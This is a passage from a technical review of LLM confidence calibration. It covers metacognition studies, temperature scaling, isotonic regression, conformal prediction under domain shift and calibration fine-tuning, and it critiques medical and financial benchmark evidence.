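Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, question whether a model's confidence reflects its own abilities. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge, without trying a task, whether it can do it, beyond what any other model could have said about the question. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question, then compared the replies with the models' actual results.

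Moran and Whiting compared pairs of models in which one predicted it could answer a question and the other predicted it couldn't. If these predictions reflected the models' own strengths, the first model should do better. The relationship between the predictions and the results averaged 0.04 on SQuAD and 0.07 on competition mathematics, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. (SQuAD is normally a reading test, but Moran and Whiting removed the passages, so it tested recall.) Between models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every set except competition mathematics, where reasoning models had solved many of the problems when asked whether they could.

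The average reply of all 20 models usually predicted a model's errors better than the model's own replies did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the 20-model average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude's own replies averaged over 20 runs. On knowledge questions, the models largely agreed on which were hard and differed mainly in how often they answered yes. That would help explain why equally accurate models can have very different ECEs, since they could rank questions in much the same order but with different levels of confidence.

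The finding is narrower than the title may suggest. On five of the six question sets, a model's own replies predicted its errors better than chance, but the model had little knowledge that other models lacked. Models in this test also gave a yes or no before answering, whereas those in most of the medical studies gave a number afterwards. A firm could still use the finding, because a second model may judge a question's difficulty just as well as the model that answers it.

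Moran and Whiting also tested whether signs of error in one kind of task carry over to another. They trained a simple program to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using the text the model wrote while judging its confidence. The program used features such as the number of hedges ("maybe") and self-corrections ("wait"), and the length of the text. When they trained and tested it on the same question set, its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.77.

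| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One set of competition mathematics | The other | 0.64 and 0.68 |
| SQuAD without passages | LegalBench | 0.67 |
| LegalBench | SQuAD without passages | 0.51 |
| Any other pair | | About 0.50 |

Scores near 0.50 between mathematics and recall fit the idea that different tasks leave different signs of error. A long self-assessment, for example, tended to accompany wrong answers in mathematics but was barely related to errors on recall. But the evidence for a recall family is weak. Training on LegalBench didn't help on SQuAD, and LegalBench is an odd example of recall because it consists of legal reasoning tasks. MMLU-Pro, which includes both mathematics and factual questions, shared almost no signs of error with any other set. The table is better evidence that the two mathematics sets resemble each other than that all tasks fall into two families.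 Its scores also come from a separate program that read the models' text, so the models' own confidence might carry over between tasks better or worse.

### Confidence before and after answering

If working through a problem gives a model extra evidence, its confidence scores should improve more on calculation than on recall after it answers. Kale tested this by asking the model for its confidence, from 0% to 100%, before it tried each question and again after it answered. Besides the trivia, the questions included 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles.

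| Model | Questions | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 / 0.194 | 0.57 / 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 / 0.315 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 / 0.286 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 / 0.108 | 0.50 / 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 / 0.472 | 0.77 / 0.70 |

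Answering first barely changed ECE on trivia and lowered it on mathematics for both models. On logic, it lowered ECE a great deal for GPT-5.4 but raised it for Claude. Kale suggests that a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty. The higher ECEs on mathematics and logic may also be partly due to harder questions.

Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers from both models by cause. Answers with fabricated facts had the highest confidence, averaging 84% before the attempt and 76% after it. Reasoning failures had the lowest, and knowledge gaps fell in between. The change in confidence didn't distinguish the three causes.

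The way answers were sorted may have produced some of this difference. Kale defines a fabricated answer as one in which the model "confidently generated" false material, and counts an answer that hedged between alternatives as a gap in knowledge. Answers that sounded sure were therefore more likely to be classed as fabricated. Kale also limited responses to 450 tokens, which is short for a logic puzzle. A low confidence rating is reasonable for an unfinished answer, and the annotators could easily have counted such an answer as a reasoning failure.

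### How far does this conflict with repeated calculation errors?

On FinQA, computation errors were the most common type among the wrong answers that small models gave in every run, and token probabilities and P(True) barely distinguished them from right answers. Kale's result seems to conflict with this, since it suggests that models partly detect when their reasoning is failing.

Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different errors. Wang's breakdown covers only unanimous errors, which excludes those the models were unsure about, while Kale averaged confidence over all wrong answers. Suppose a model makes 100 calculation errors, 40 at 95% confidence and 60 at 45%. The average is 65%, well below the 76% for fabricated answers, but 40 of the errors would still pass a 90% confidence threshold.

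Even the lowest average confidence of the three groups isn't necessarily low. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence after answering had a Brier score of 0.46, where lower is better. Stating 50% confidence on every puzzle would have scored 0.25, so the model was almost certainly highly confident in many wrong answers.

The questions also differ in how hard they look. Math forum problems and logic puzzles look hard, while most FinQA questions look routine because they need only one or two operations. Moran and Whiting suspect that confidence follows surface features such as length and vocabulary. If so, a model could have low confidence on a puzzle it fails and high confidence on a simple subtraction that uses a number from the wrong row. Kale's categories also don't match Wang's. Kale counted the misuse of a theorem as fabricated knowledge, so a wrong formula in a financial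 calculation might have gone into the high-confidence group.

Calculation alone doesn't seem to stop agreement between runs from indicating which answers are correct. Steyvers and colleagues measured the self-consistency of three models over ten runs. Its AUROC on GSM8K was between 0.82 and 0.87, about as good as on trivia, while Wang's three models ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 on FinQA. GSM8K questions are short and contain no table with several similar rows, so the models had fewer chances to repeat the same misreading. ECE was much higher on GSM8K (0.21 to 0.27) than on trivia (0.04 to 0.11), but accuracy was also far lower. Two of the three models had accuracy on MMLU-Pro within eight points of their GSM8K accuracy, and their ECE was about the same on both.

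The remaining conflict is over whether a strong model is less confident in a wrong calculation on a filing than in a right one. Wang tested only small models, and Kale tested no filings. Someone could settle this by having a current model state its confidence on FinQA and sorting its errors using the experts' calculations, as Wang did, instead of by how confident the answers sound.

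## Can a correction fitted on one set of questions be used on another?

A correction can remove most of a model's calibration error on the questions used to fit it and still make calibration worse on a different set. The correction depends on how often answers with a given score are right, which changes with the subject, the difficulty and the evidence available to the model. No one seems to have fitted a correction on medical exams alone and then tested it on FinQA or TAT-QA, so the evidence comes from corrections fitted on one set and tested on another in other combinations.

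### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores $z_k$ for the possible answers by one number, $T$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. Researchers fit $T$ on questions with known answers, usually by choosing the value that gives the right answers the highest probability overall.

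Suppose there are two possible outcomes and the model gives one of them 95%. At a temperature of 2, this becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.95}}{\sqrt{0.95}+\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 0.81.$$

Lowering a raw score of 95% to 81% is the right correction for a set of questions where answers with that score are correct 81% of the time. On an easier set, where they are correct 93% of the time, the raw score is only 2 points too high, but the corrected score is 12 points too low.

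Temperature scaling always preserves the order of confidence scores when there are two outcomes, but it can change the order when there are four options. At a temperature of 2, an answer at 75% with the remaining probability spread evenly over three other options falls to 50%, while an answer at 73% with the remainder on a single other option falls only to 62%. AUROC can therefore change too, although *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) makes the common claim that temperature scaling leaves it unchanged because the order is preserved.

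Isotonic regression fits a curve instead of a single number. It maps each raw score to the accuracy of answers with that score, on the condition that the curve never goes down. Suppose three equally large groups of answers have scores of 70%, 80% and 90%, and their accuracies are 50%, 40% and 80%. The first two accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and maps both scores to 45%. It maps 90% to 80%. The method can create ties, like the one between the first two groups, but otherwise keeps the scores in the same order.

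*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested whether temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, work on another, MIMIC-CXR. ECE did not consistently improve on MIMIC-CXR. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, but this is weaker evidence of a failed transfer because the temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in right and wrong predictions alike.

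### A separate temperature for each exam

In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya tested two models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and an Arabic adaptation of Llama 2 called Jais. The models answered 2,816 English questions from MedMCQA and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions from MedAraBench. Mariya read confidence from the probabilities of the option letters, fitted a temperature on a random half of each exam and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this 20 times.

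| Model and exam | Accuracy | Average raw confidence | Raw ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 95% | 0.386 | 8.7 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 92% | 0.486 | 10.9 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 37% | 61% | 0.242 | 3.4 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 62% | 0.309 | 5.7 | 0.042 |

A single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the error, but each temperature was fitted on questions from the same exam it was tested on. Mariya did not try the English temperature on the Arabic exam. It might have worked fairly well, because the two temperatures have similar effects. If Qwen gives an answer 99.99% against one alternative, the English temperature lowers that to 74% and the Arabic one to 70%. But both are multiple-choice medical exams, and a set of calculation questions could need a very different temperature.

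Scaling made Jais's scores well calibrated but not very useful. On the Arabic exam, 98% of its scaled scores fell in the two lowest bins in use, which averaged 27% and 33%, close to what guessing would give. Its AUROC was 0.58 on the Arabic exam and 0.60 on the English exam, where Qwen's was 0.73.

In one random half of the English exam, Qwen's scaled scores were instead too low for its most confident answers. The top 169 had an average score of 83%, but 92% of them were right. No answer scored above 90%, so a clinic that accepted only answers above that threshold would have accepted none, even though those 169 as a group were as accurate as it wanted.

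Ranking the answers by the gap between the top two options avoids this problem. When Mariya kept only the fifth of the answers with the largest gap, Qwen's error rate fell from 0.439 to 0.098 on the English exam and from 0.570 to 0.354 on the Arabic exam. Jais improved less, from 0.631 to 0.448 in English and from 0.692 to 0.543 in Arabic. Temperature scaling doesn't change this ranking, so selecting the top fifth requires no correction, but measuring its error rate still requires questions with known answers.

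### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a score. The user chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 10%, and the method builds sets that should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, used the version known as split conformal prediction, which works like this:

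1. Take $n$ labelled questions and find the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to the correct option of each. Compute $s_i = 1 - p_i$, which is large when the model gave the correct option a low probability.
2. Sort these values and use the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $q$.
3. For a new question, return every option $k$ for which $1 - p_k \le q$.

With 99 labelled questions and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the model gives A 60%, B 25%, C 10% and D 5%, the method returns A and B.

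The guarantee is

$$P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The 90% guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the new question is exchangeable with the 99 labelled ones, meaning that each of the 100 questions was equally likely to be the new one. The new question's value of $s$ is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 labelled values.

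A change of field breaks this condition. The threshold of 0.85 works because the correct option had a probability of at least 15% on about 90% of the labelled questions. If this is true of only 80% of the questions in a new field, the sets will contain the right answer 80% of the time. A user can't detect the shortfall without checking answers, because the sets will look no different.

Kumar and colleagues saw a drop of this kind with LLaMA-13B, an early open model. When they fitted the threshold on high school computer science questions and tested it on business ethics questions, the answer sets contained the right answer about 83% of the time instead of 90%. The shortfall was smaller between related subjects of similar difficulty, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

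In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 16 open models and all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model was well below 90% on some pairs, and several were below 90% on more than half.

One remedy uses new questions without their answers. A small program is trained to tell the old questions from the new ones, and old questions that resemble the new ones are given more weight when the method sets its threshold. If there are equal numbers of old and new questions, an old question that the program gives a 75% chance of being new counts three times as much as one it gives a 50% chance. This raised the median coverage (the share of answer sets that contain the right answer) for all 16 models, but made the answer sets somewhat larger. It can't restore the full guarantee, because how far coverage could fall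 short depends on the new questions' answers, which the method doesn't use. If the old questions were about nerves and the new ones about operating expenses, the method would also have few similar questions to give more weight.

### Guaranteed coverage with large sets

Mariya also tested conformal prediction, again fitting and testing on the same exam. Average coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of two models, two exams, raw or scaled probabilities, and targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

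The sets were often too large to help. With scaled probabilities and a target of 90%, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options on the English exam and 78% on the Arabic one. Jais's sets contained 86% and 89%, which is hardly better than picking 90% of the options at random. Qwen's sets included every option on a quarter of the English questions, and Jais's on more than half.

The guarantee also applies only to all the sets together. Qwen returned a single option on 23% of the English questions, and that option was right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for single options on the Arabic exam. Coverage also varied by subject and was 81% in English microbiology, although that figure comes from just 74 questions. A clinic that acted only when the set had one option would be relying on a rate that conformal prediction doesn't control.

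FinQA questions have no answer options, so a conformal set would need candidate answers from another source, such as repeated runs. This would fail for Qwen3-8B, which gave the same wrong number in all nine runs on 19% of Wang's FinQA questions. A set of those nine answers could not contain the right one, so coverage could not exceed about 81% at any threshold.

### Training a model to state better confidence

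Fine-tuning changes the model's stated confidence instead of correcting it afterwards. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) built training data for experiments with arithmetic, trivia and MMLU-Pro. They ran the model ten times on each question, measured how many runs agreed, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement in eight of ten runs might correspond to 35% accuracy, so the model would learn to state about 35% confidence.

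They then tested the models on three question sets not used in training: MetaMedQA (clinical cases), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The last column is for models that had also learned to choose which of two questions they would answer more consistently.

| Model and test set | Accuracy before training | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
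| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 58% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 62% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 56% | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 80% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The medical and legal results are the best evidence that better calibration can carry over to a new field. The models also got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On MetaMedQA, training without the comparisons raised AUROC, which measures this ability, from 0.71 to 0.75 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.54 to 0.71 for Llama-3.1-70B, so the models did more than lower their confidence uniformly.

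On TruthfulQA, though, ECE got worse for both models, probably because the training questions were much harder for them. Steyvers and colleagues had left out many of the questions on which all ten runs agreed, and GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% to 49% right on test questions chosen in the same way. A model trained on questions this hard will probably be underconfident on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1-mini got 81% right. Its AUROC there still rose from 0.67 to 0.73, which suggests that it got better at ranking its answers but that its overall confidence level was wrong.

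Variety in the training questions also mattered. Llama-3.1-70B's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.54 to 0.06 after training on MMLU-Pro, but only to 0.20 after training on arithmetic and 0.32 after training on trivia.

### When the model gets new evidence

A correction can fail even when the model and the kind of question stay the same. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (2026) had three open models answer questions that require combining several facts. The models answered first from memory, then again after each of three retrieval steps, which supplied relevant passages mixed with distracting ones. Chhikara used isotonic regression to fit a correction for each model on 4,910 questions answered from memory, then applied it to 2,457 new questions at every step.

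| Model | From memory, raw / corrected ECE | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.442 / 0.025 | 0.274 / 0.181 | 0.273 / 0.167 | 0.154 / 0.230 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.277 / 0.025 | 0.122 / 0.095 | 0.127 / 0.086 | 0.061 / 0.080 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.255 / 0.020 | 0.220 / 0.055 | 0.210 / 0.070 | 0.128 / 0.146 |

The correction nearly eliminated the calibration error on answers from memory and still helped after one or two steps. After three steps, it made calibration worse for all three models. Most of Mistral's answers after three steps had a raw confidence of about 93%, and 79% of them were right. The correction lowered their scores to 56%, so answers that had been 14 points overconfident became 23 points underconfident.

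A correction fitted on MedQA may not work on FinQA. Models usually answer MedQA questions from memory, while each FinQA question comes with a page from a financial report. The correction would be based on the error rate of recalled answers, which may differ from the error rate of answers based on a supplied page.

Chhikara also fitted each correction on a combined set of questions, about three-quarters from HotpotQA and the rest from the harder MuSiQue. Qwen3-235B gave an answer only if its corrected confidence reached 70%, and otherwise retrieved more evidence. Its answers were right 80% of the time on HotpotQA but only 60% of the time on MuSiQue, so the 70% threshold did not match its accuracy on either set.

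### Groups with opposite errors

Overconfidence on one group of questions can cancel underconfidence on another. The model that gave 90% confidence to every answer got 100% of the cardiology questions and 80% of the dermatology questions right. Because its ECE was zero, neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression would change its scores. But at a clinic where 90% of the questions are about dermatology, its accuracy would be 82%, and the same scores would be 8 points too high.

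Splitting the questions by topic reveals the problem if someone thinks of the right topics. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, propose a way to find such groups without naming them first. For each answer, they calculate the residual $r_i$, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the confidence. They then estimate the local error at a question $x$ as a weighted average over questions close to it:

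$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}.$$

The weight $K$ is larger for questions closer to $x$. A negative result means the model is overconfident on questions like $x$, and a positive one means it is underconfident.

Deciding which questions are close is the difficult part. A small network learns to arrange the questions, based on the model's activations, so that the average residual in each neighbourhood is as far from zero as possible. If it placed the cardiology and dermatology questions together, their average residuals of +0.1 and −0.1 would cancel, so it does better by separating them. A penalty on very small neighbourhoods stops it from isolating single questions and fitting noise.

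Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied this to 12 models and four datasets, including MedMCQA. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error of the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that group contained 41% of the test questions on average. They then shuffled the training labels for six combinations and searched again. For Llama-3.2-1B on MedMCQA, the worst group's excess error was 0.084 with the real labels and zero with shuffled ones, so the pattern was not just noise.

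They also used the local errors to correct the scores. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall but often made it worse for questions on which the model was already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and underconfident groups without worsening calibration on the well-calibrated questions.

The method needs the model's activations, so it can't be used on commercial models that return only text. It also doesn't describe the groups it finds. The MedMCQA figures may contain a small error, because the sample of about 193,000 questions seems to include the 6,150 test questions that have no public answers. Those are only about 3% of the total, so they probably don't explain the result.

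### What to refit, and how many labelled questions it takes

Anyone who uses a correction should refit or at least retest it after changing the subject, model, prompt, method of reading confidence or evidence supplied. The same applies to a new question set within one subject, since Wang's probe ranked answers less well when it was moved between FinQA and TAT-QA, which are both financial.

The number of labelled questions needed depends mostly on how much the correction has to learn. The figures below are rough estimates for the first three methods and are based on the studies above for the last two.

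| Method | What it fits | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | About 200 |
| Conformal prediction | One threshold | 100 to 1,000 |
| Isotonic regression | A curve | About 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning for confidence | The model itself | 4,800, with ten runs each |
| Correction for hidden groups | A map of the questions | About 10,000 or more |

The estimate for temperature scaling is based on how little Mariya's temperatures varied between random halves of an exam. With 200 questions, the temperature for Qwen on the English exam would usually be within about 20% of its best value, which means an error of at most five points for an answer with a scaled score of 74%. MedQA's 1,272 development questions and FinQA's 883 are more than enough for this accuracy.

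Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee is an average over all possible labelled samples, so the true coverage for any one sample may be higher or lower. This variation shrinks as the number of labelled questions grows. With 99 questions, the true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95%, and with 999, between 88% and 92%.

A strong model needs a larger sample because it makes few mistakes. If it gets 95% of questions right, 200 questions will contain only about ten errors, and 50 may contain none. With no errors in the sample, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every score into 100%. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) found a similar problem when recalibrating programs that detect emotions in text. On one dataset, about 50 labelled examples were nearly as good as the full set. On another, small random samples often contained no examples of the rarer emotions, but 25 labelled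 examples were enough when the sample was guaranteed to include some of those emotions. On a third, adding labels barely helped, so a larger sample doesn't fix every failed transfer.

Testing the correction requires a different sample from the one used to fit it. If about 80% of the accepted answers are right, checking 250 of them measures their accuracy to within about five percentage points, and checking 700 to within three.

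## Do benchmark results carry over to patients and markets?

Some patterns from the benchmarks also appear in practice, but the specific figures don't carry over. Models that are about 95% accurate on real patient records can still differ threefold in expected calibration error. On intensive-care patients, a recent model was about equally confident in its right and wrong predictions. There is very little evidence on calibration for investment decisions.

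### What an exam question has that a patient doesn't

Unlike an exam question, a patient's record or an investment decision may lack a single agreed answer, the information needed to reach it and a list of options.

Even experts sometimes answer the same question differently when they reread a finished record. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), an oncologist answered 1,927 questions about breast cancer patients twice, two months apart, and the answers matched 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the other 242 questions, which was reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital still has to treat patients whose records are ambiguous.

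Missing information lowers the accuracy anyone could reach, so a calibrated model has to lower its confidence to match. A doctor may also have to choose a treatment before the test results arrive, or decide which test to order. Doctors also don't get a list of four diagnoses that is certain to include the right one. When researchers removed the right option from MedMCQA questions, models often chose a wrong one.

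### Cases built to defeat habit

For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which the usual answer is wrong. One question mentions a blood thinner, which usually points to bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option is to gather more information.

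Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models of the time scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Kim and colleagues used self-consistency over 15 runs as the confidence score. All four models were overconfident, and smaller models were generally worse.

The method probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the randomness, and varied the runs by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Runs that similar will tend to agree whether or not the answer is right. But the same method gave much better Brier scores on 254 ordinary clinical questions, where the models were also far more accurate. Agreement between runs apparently didn't fall enough on the harder questions to match the drop in accuracy.

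The answer key may be less reliable than an exam's, since most of the physicians gave answers it marks wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. On those 20, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine and consistently wrong on eight. Kim and colleagues argue that faulty questions would have produced inconsistent answers instead. That is true of ambiguous questions, but if the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer will be marked consistently wrong. They also say that doctors are unlikely to see these cases, so the results are better evidence of how models fail than of how often they fail.

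Newer models make similar mistakes. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but changes the key evidence, so the correct diagnosis is different. When GPT-5 got the first case right, it repeated that diagnosis on the second 52% of the time. The rate was 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5 got only 54% of the unaltered cases right, while *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that it scored 95.8% on MedQA. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the unaltered cases. They kept only those whose two leading diagnoses had probabilities within half a percentage point of each other in the source data. Nobody could choose between two such diagnoses much better than chance, so a calibrated model would give its answer about 50% confidence at most.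 These cases would be excellent for testing calibration, but the study measured only accuracy.

False information in the question can also make a model much less accurate. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 29.9% when the researchers added focused misleading context. More reasoning didn't help, since the model scored 32.6% on the misleading version with its reasoning set to low. A confidence score from the clean questions would be of little use for a patient whose notes contain a confidently stated mistake.

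### Locating seizures from descriptions

*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives in epilepsy* (Dani, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,269 descriptions of seizures. Each model divided its confidence among seven brain regions where the seizure could have started. The correct answers came from published cases in which surgeons removed part of the brain and the seizures stopped, which is about the strongest evidence available of where they started.

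The best model, GPT-4, had an F1 score of 52% with a plain prompt. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Two clinicians scored 49% and 47%, though on only 81 of the descriptions. A baseline that always named the most common region scored 38%. All eight models are now several generations old.

Dani and colleagues conclude that high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. That is surely right, but their confidence score isn't an estimate of the chance of being right. It is the same measure of concentration that Yax and colleagues used. If a model splits its confidence evenly between two of the seven regions, the score is

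$$1 - \frac{\log_2 2}{\log_2 7} = 1 - \frac{1}{2.807} \approx 0.64,$$

even though either region has only a 50% chance.

Another problem is that the formula for the paper's reliability diagram groups answers by the probability the model gave to the true region, which nobody knows in advance. Any answer with more than 50% on the true region would then automatically be right. This may only be a notation error, but it makes the calibration results hard to use.

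Among the prompting methods, combining five runs raised confidence by about 35% and the median F1 score by about 10%. Telling GPT-4 that it was an expert epileptologist also raised both. Better prompts improved Brier scores too, so the extra confidence may have been justified.

These descriptions are also tidier than what a neurologist hears. The researchers corrected spelling, expanded abbreviations and removed uninformative words, and the source contains only cases that someone chose to publish.

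### Questions about whole patient records

The Finnish study is closer to daily work. Saukkoriipi and colleagues gave open models the full records of 183 patients, mostly in Finnish, and asked up to 21 set questions about each patient, such as which breast had the tumour. Removing ambiguous questions left 1,664. To measure calibration, they had the models choose from a fixed list of answers and calculated a probability for each one.

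The table shows the larger general models and one medical model. Average confidence and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 98.8% | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.1% | 96.4% | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 88.5% | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 83.4% | 0.123 | 0.043 |
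| MedGemma-27B | 93.7% | 74.4% | 0.193 | 0.063 |

Llama-3.1-70B's ECE of 0.123 comes from underconfidence. A hospital that used its scores would check many right answers unnecessarily, but it wouldn't accept more errors than the scores implied. Llama-3.3-70B has the lowest ECE in the table, at 0.039, but assigning 100% confidence to all its answers would have given an ECE of 0.050. The study doesn't report AUROC, so we don't know which model's scores are better at identifying errors.

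The way the researchers calculated confidence may have caused some of the underconfidence. They took the geometric mean of each option's token probabilities and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose the right option is one token with a probability of 0.95, and a wrong option is two tokens with probabilities of 0.04 and 1. The wrong option's real probability is 0.04, but its geometric mean is 0.20, so confidence in the right option drops to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83. The effect is smaller for models with more extreme probabilities, which could help explain why Llama-3.3-70B isn't underconfident.

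An oncologist then reviewed the 78 free-text answers from Llama-3.1-70B that the automatic grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were right, and 15 had errors that didn't matter clinically. The other 48, or 2.9% of all answers, had errors that could affect care. ECE counts a harmless mistake the same as one that changes a patient's treatment.

Errors also clustered by question. The models' accuracy ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery. A model could therefore have a low ECE over all 21 questions even if its confidence scores were badly wrong on one of them.

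### A newer model in intensive care

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Thinking on the records of 216 patients with bleeding around the brain. Unlike the Finnish questions, this task required a forecast. The model estimated the risk that a patient would later develop a dangerous shortage of blood flow, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5, and stated its confidence in each estimate.

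The risk estimates were fairly good. Their AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75, about the same as two experienced specialists'. Their Brier score was 0.18 to 0.19, compared with 0.21 for giving every patient the average risk of 30%. Calibration was close on day 1, but by day 5 the model slightly overestimated the risk.

The separate confidence score was much less useful because it barely distinguished right predictions from wrong ones, averaging about 74% on the right ones and 73% on the wrong ones. About a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong, which Ay and colleagues emphasise, but that is about what 75% confidence implies. A doctor would do better to look at the estimated risk and ignore the model's confidence in it.

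Repeating the question wouldn't have helped much either. When the researchers ran the model three times on each of 20 patients, the estimated risk changed by only 3.9 percentage points on average. The model repeated its wrong predictions as consistently as its correct ones, much like small models on FinQA.

For 15 of the 216 patients, a panel of three specialists couldn't decide whether the complication had occurred. Seven were brain-dead, and the other eight died before doctors could examine them properly. The main analysis excluded these 15, along with patients who died or moved to another hospital before day 5. The model's day-5 AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.78, depending on how the 15 are counted. The missing labels are for the sickest patients, whom a hospital would most want the model to get right.

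Older models did no better on a simpler task with real reports. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, and Grok gave 69% of its answers the maximum confidence score of 10.

### A filing can be checked today, a forecast can't

The answer to a FinQA question can be worked out from the page supplied with it. An analyst who doubts that operating expenses grew by 12.5% can find the two figures and check, and a model that reads the page properly can justifiably be almost 100% confident. But even a model that reads the page perfectly can't be sure whether the company's shares will rise tomorrow. A good forecaster might put the chance at 52%, and that forecast wouldn't necessarily be wrong if the shares fell.

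Checking calibration on forecasts means waiting for many outcomes, and the market may have changed by then. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, a published forecast can also change the price it is meant to predict. Answering a question about last year's expenses does not change those expenses.

Forecasting tests often let the model see information from after the forecast time. FinBench, which Ghosh and Devarakonda published in July 2026, addresses this by giving the model only prices and news time-stamped no later than each forecast. The model predicts the 15:55 price three times a day, at 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30. It may still have learned about later events in training, so a test on past dates is safe only for models whose training data ends before those dates.

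For each stock, the model gives the probability that the price will rise and a range that should contain the return 80% of the time. The Brier score measures the error in the probability, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Winkler score for the range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the return falls outside it. Lower is better on both. If a stock rises 1.5%, a range from −1% to 1% scores 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7, and a range from −2% to 2% scores 4. If the stock rises only 0.5%, both ranges contain the return, so the narrower one scores better, with 2 against 4.

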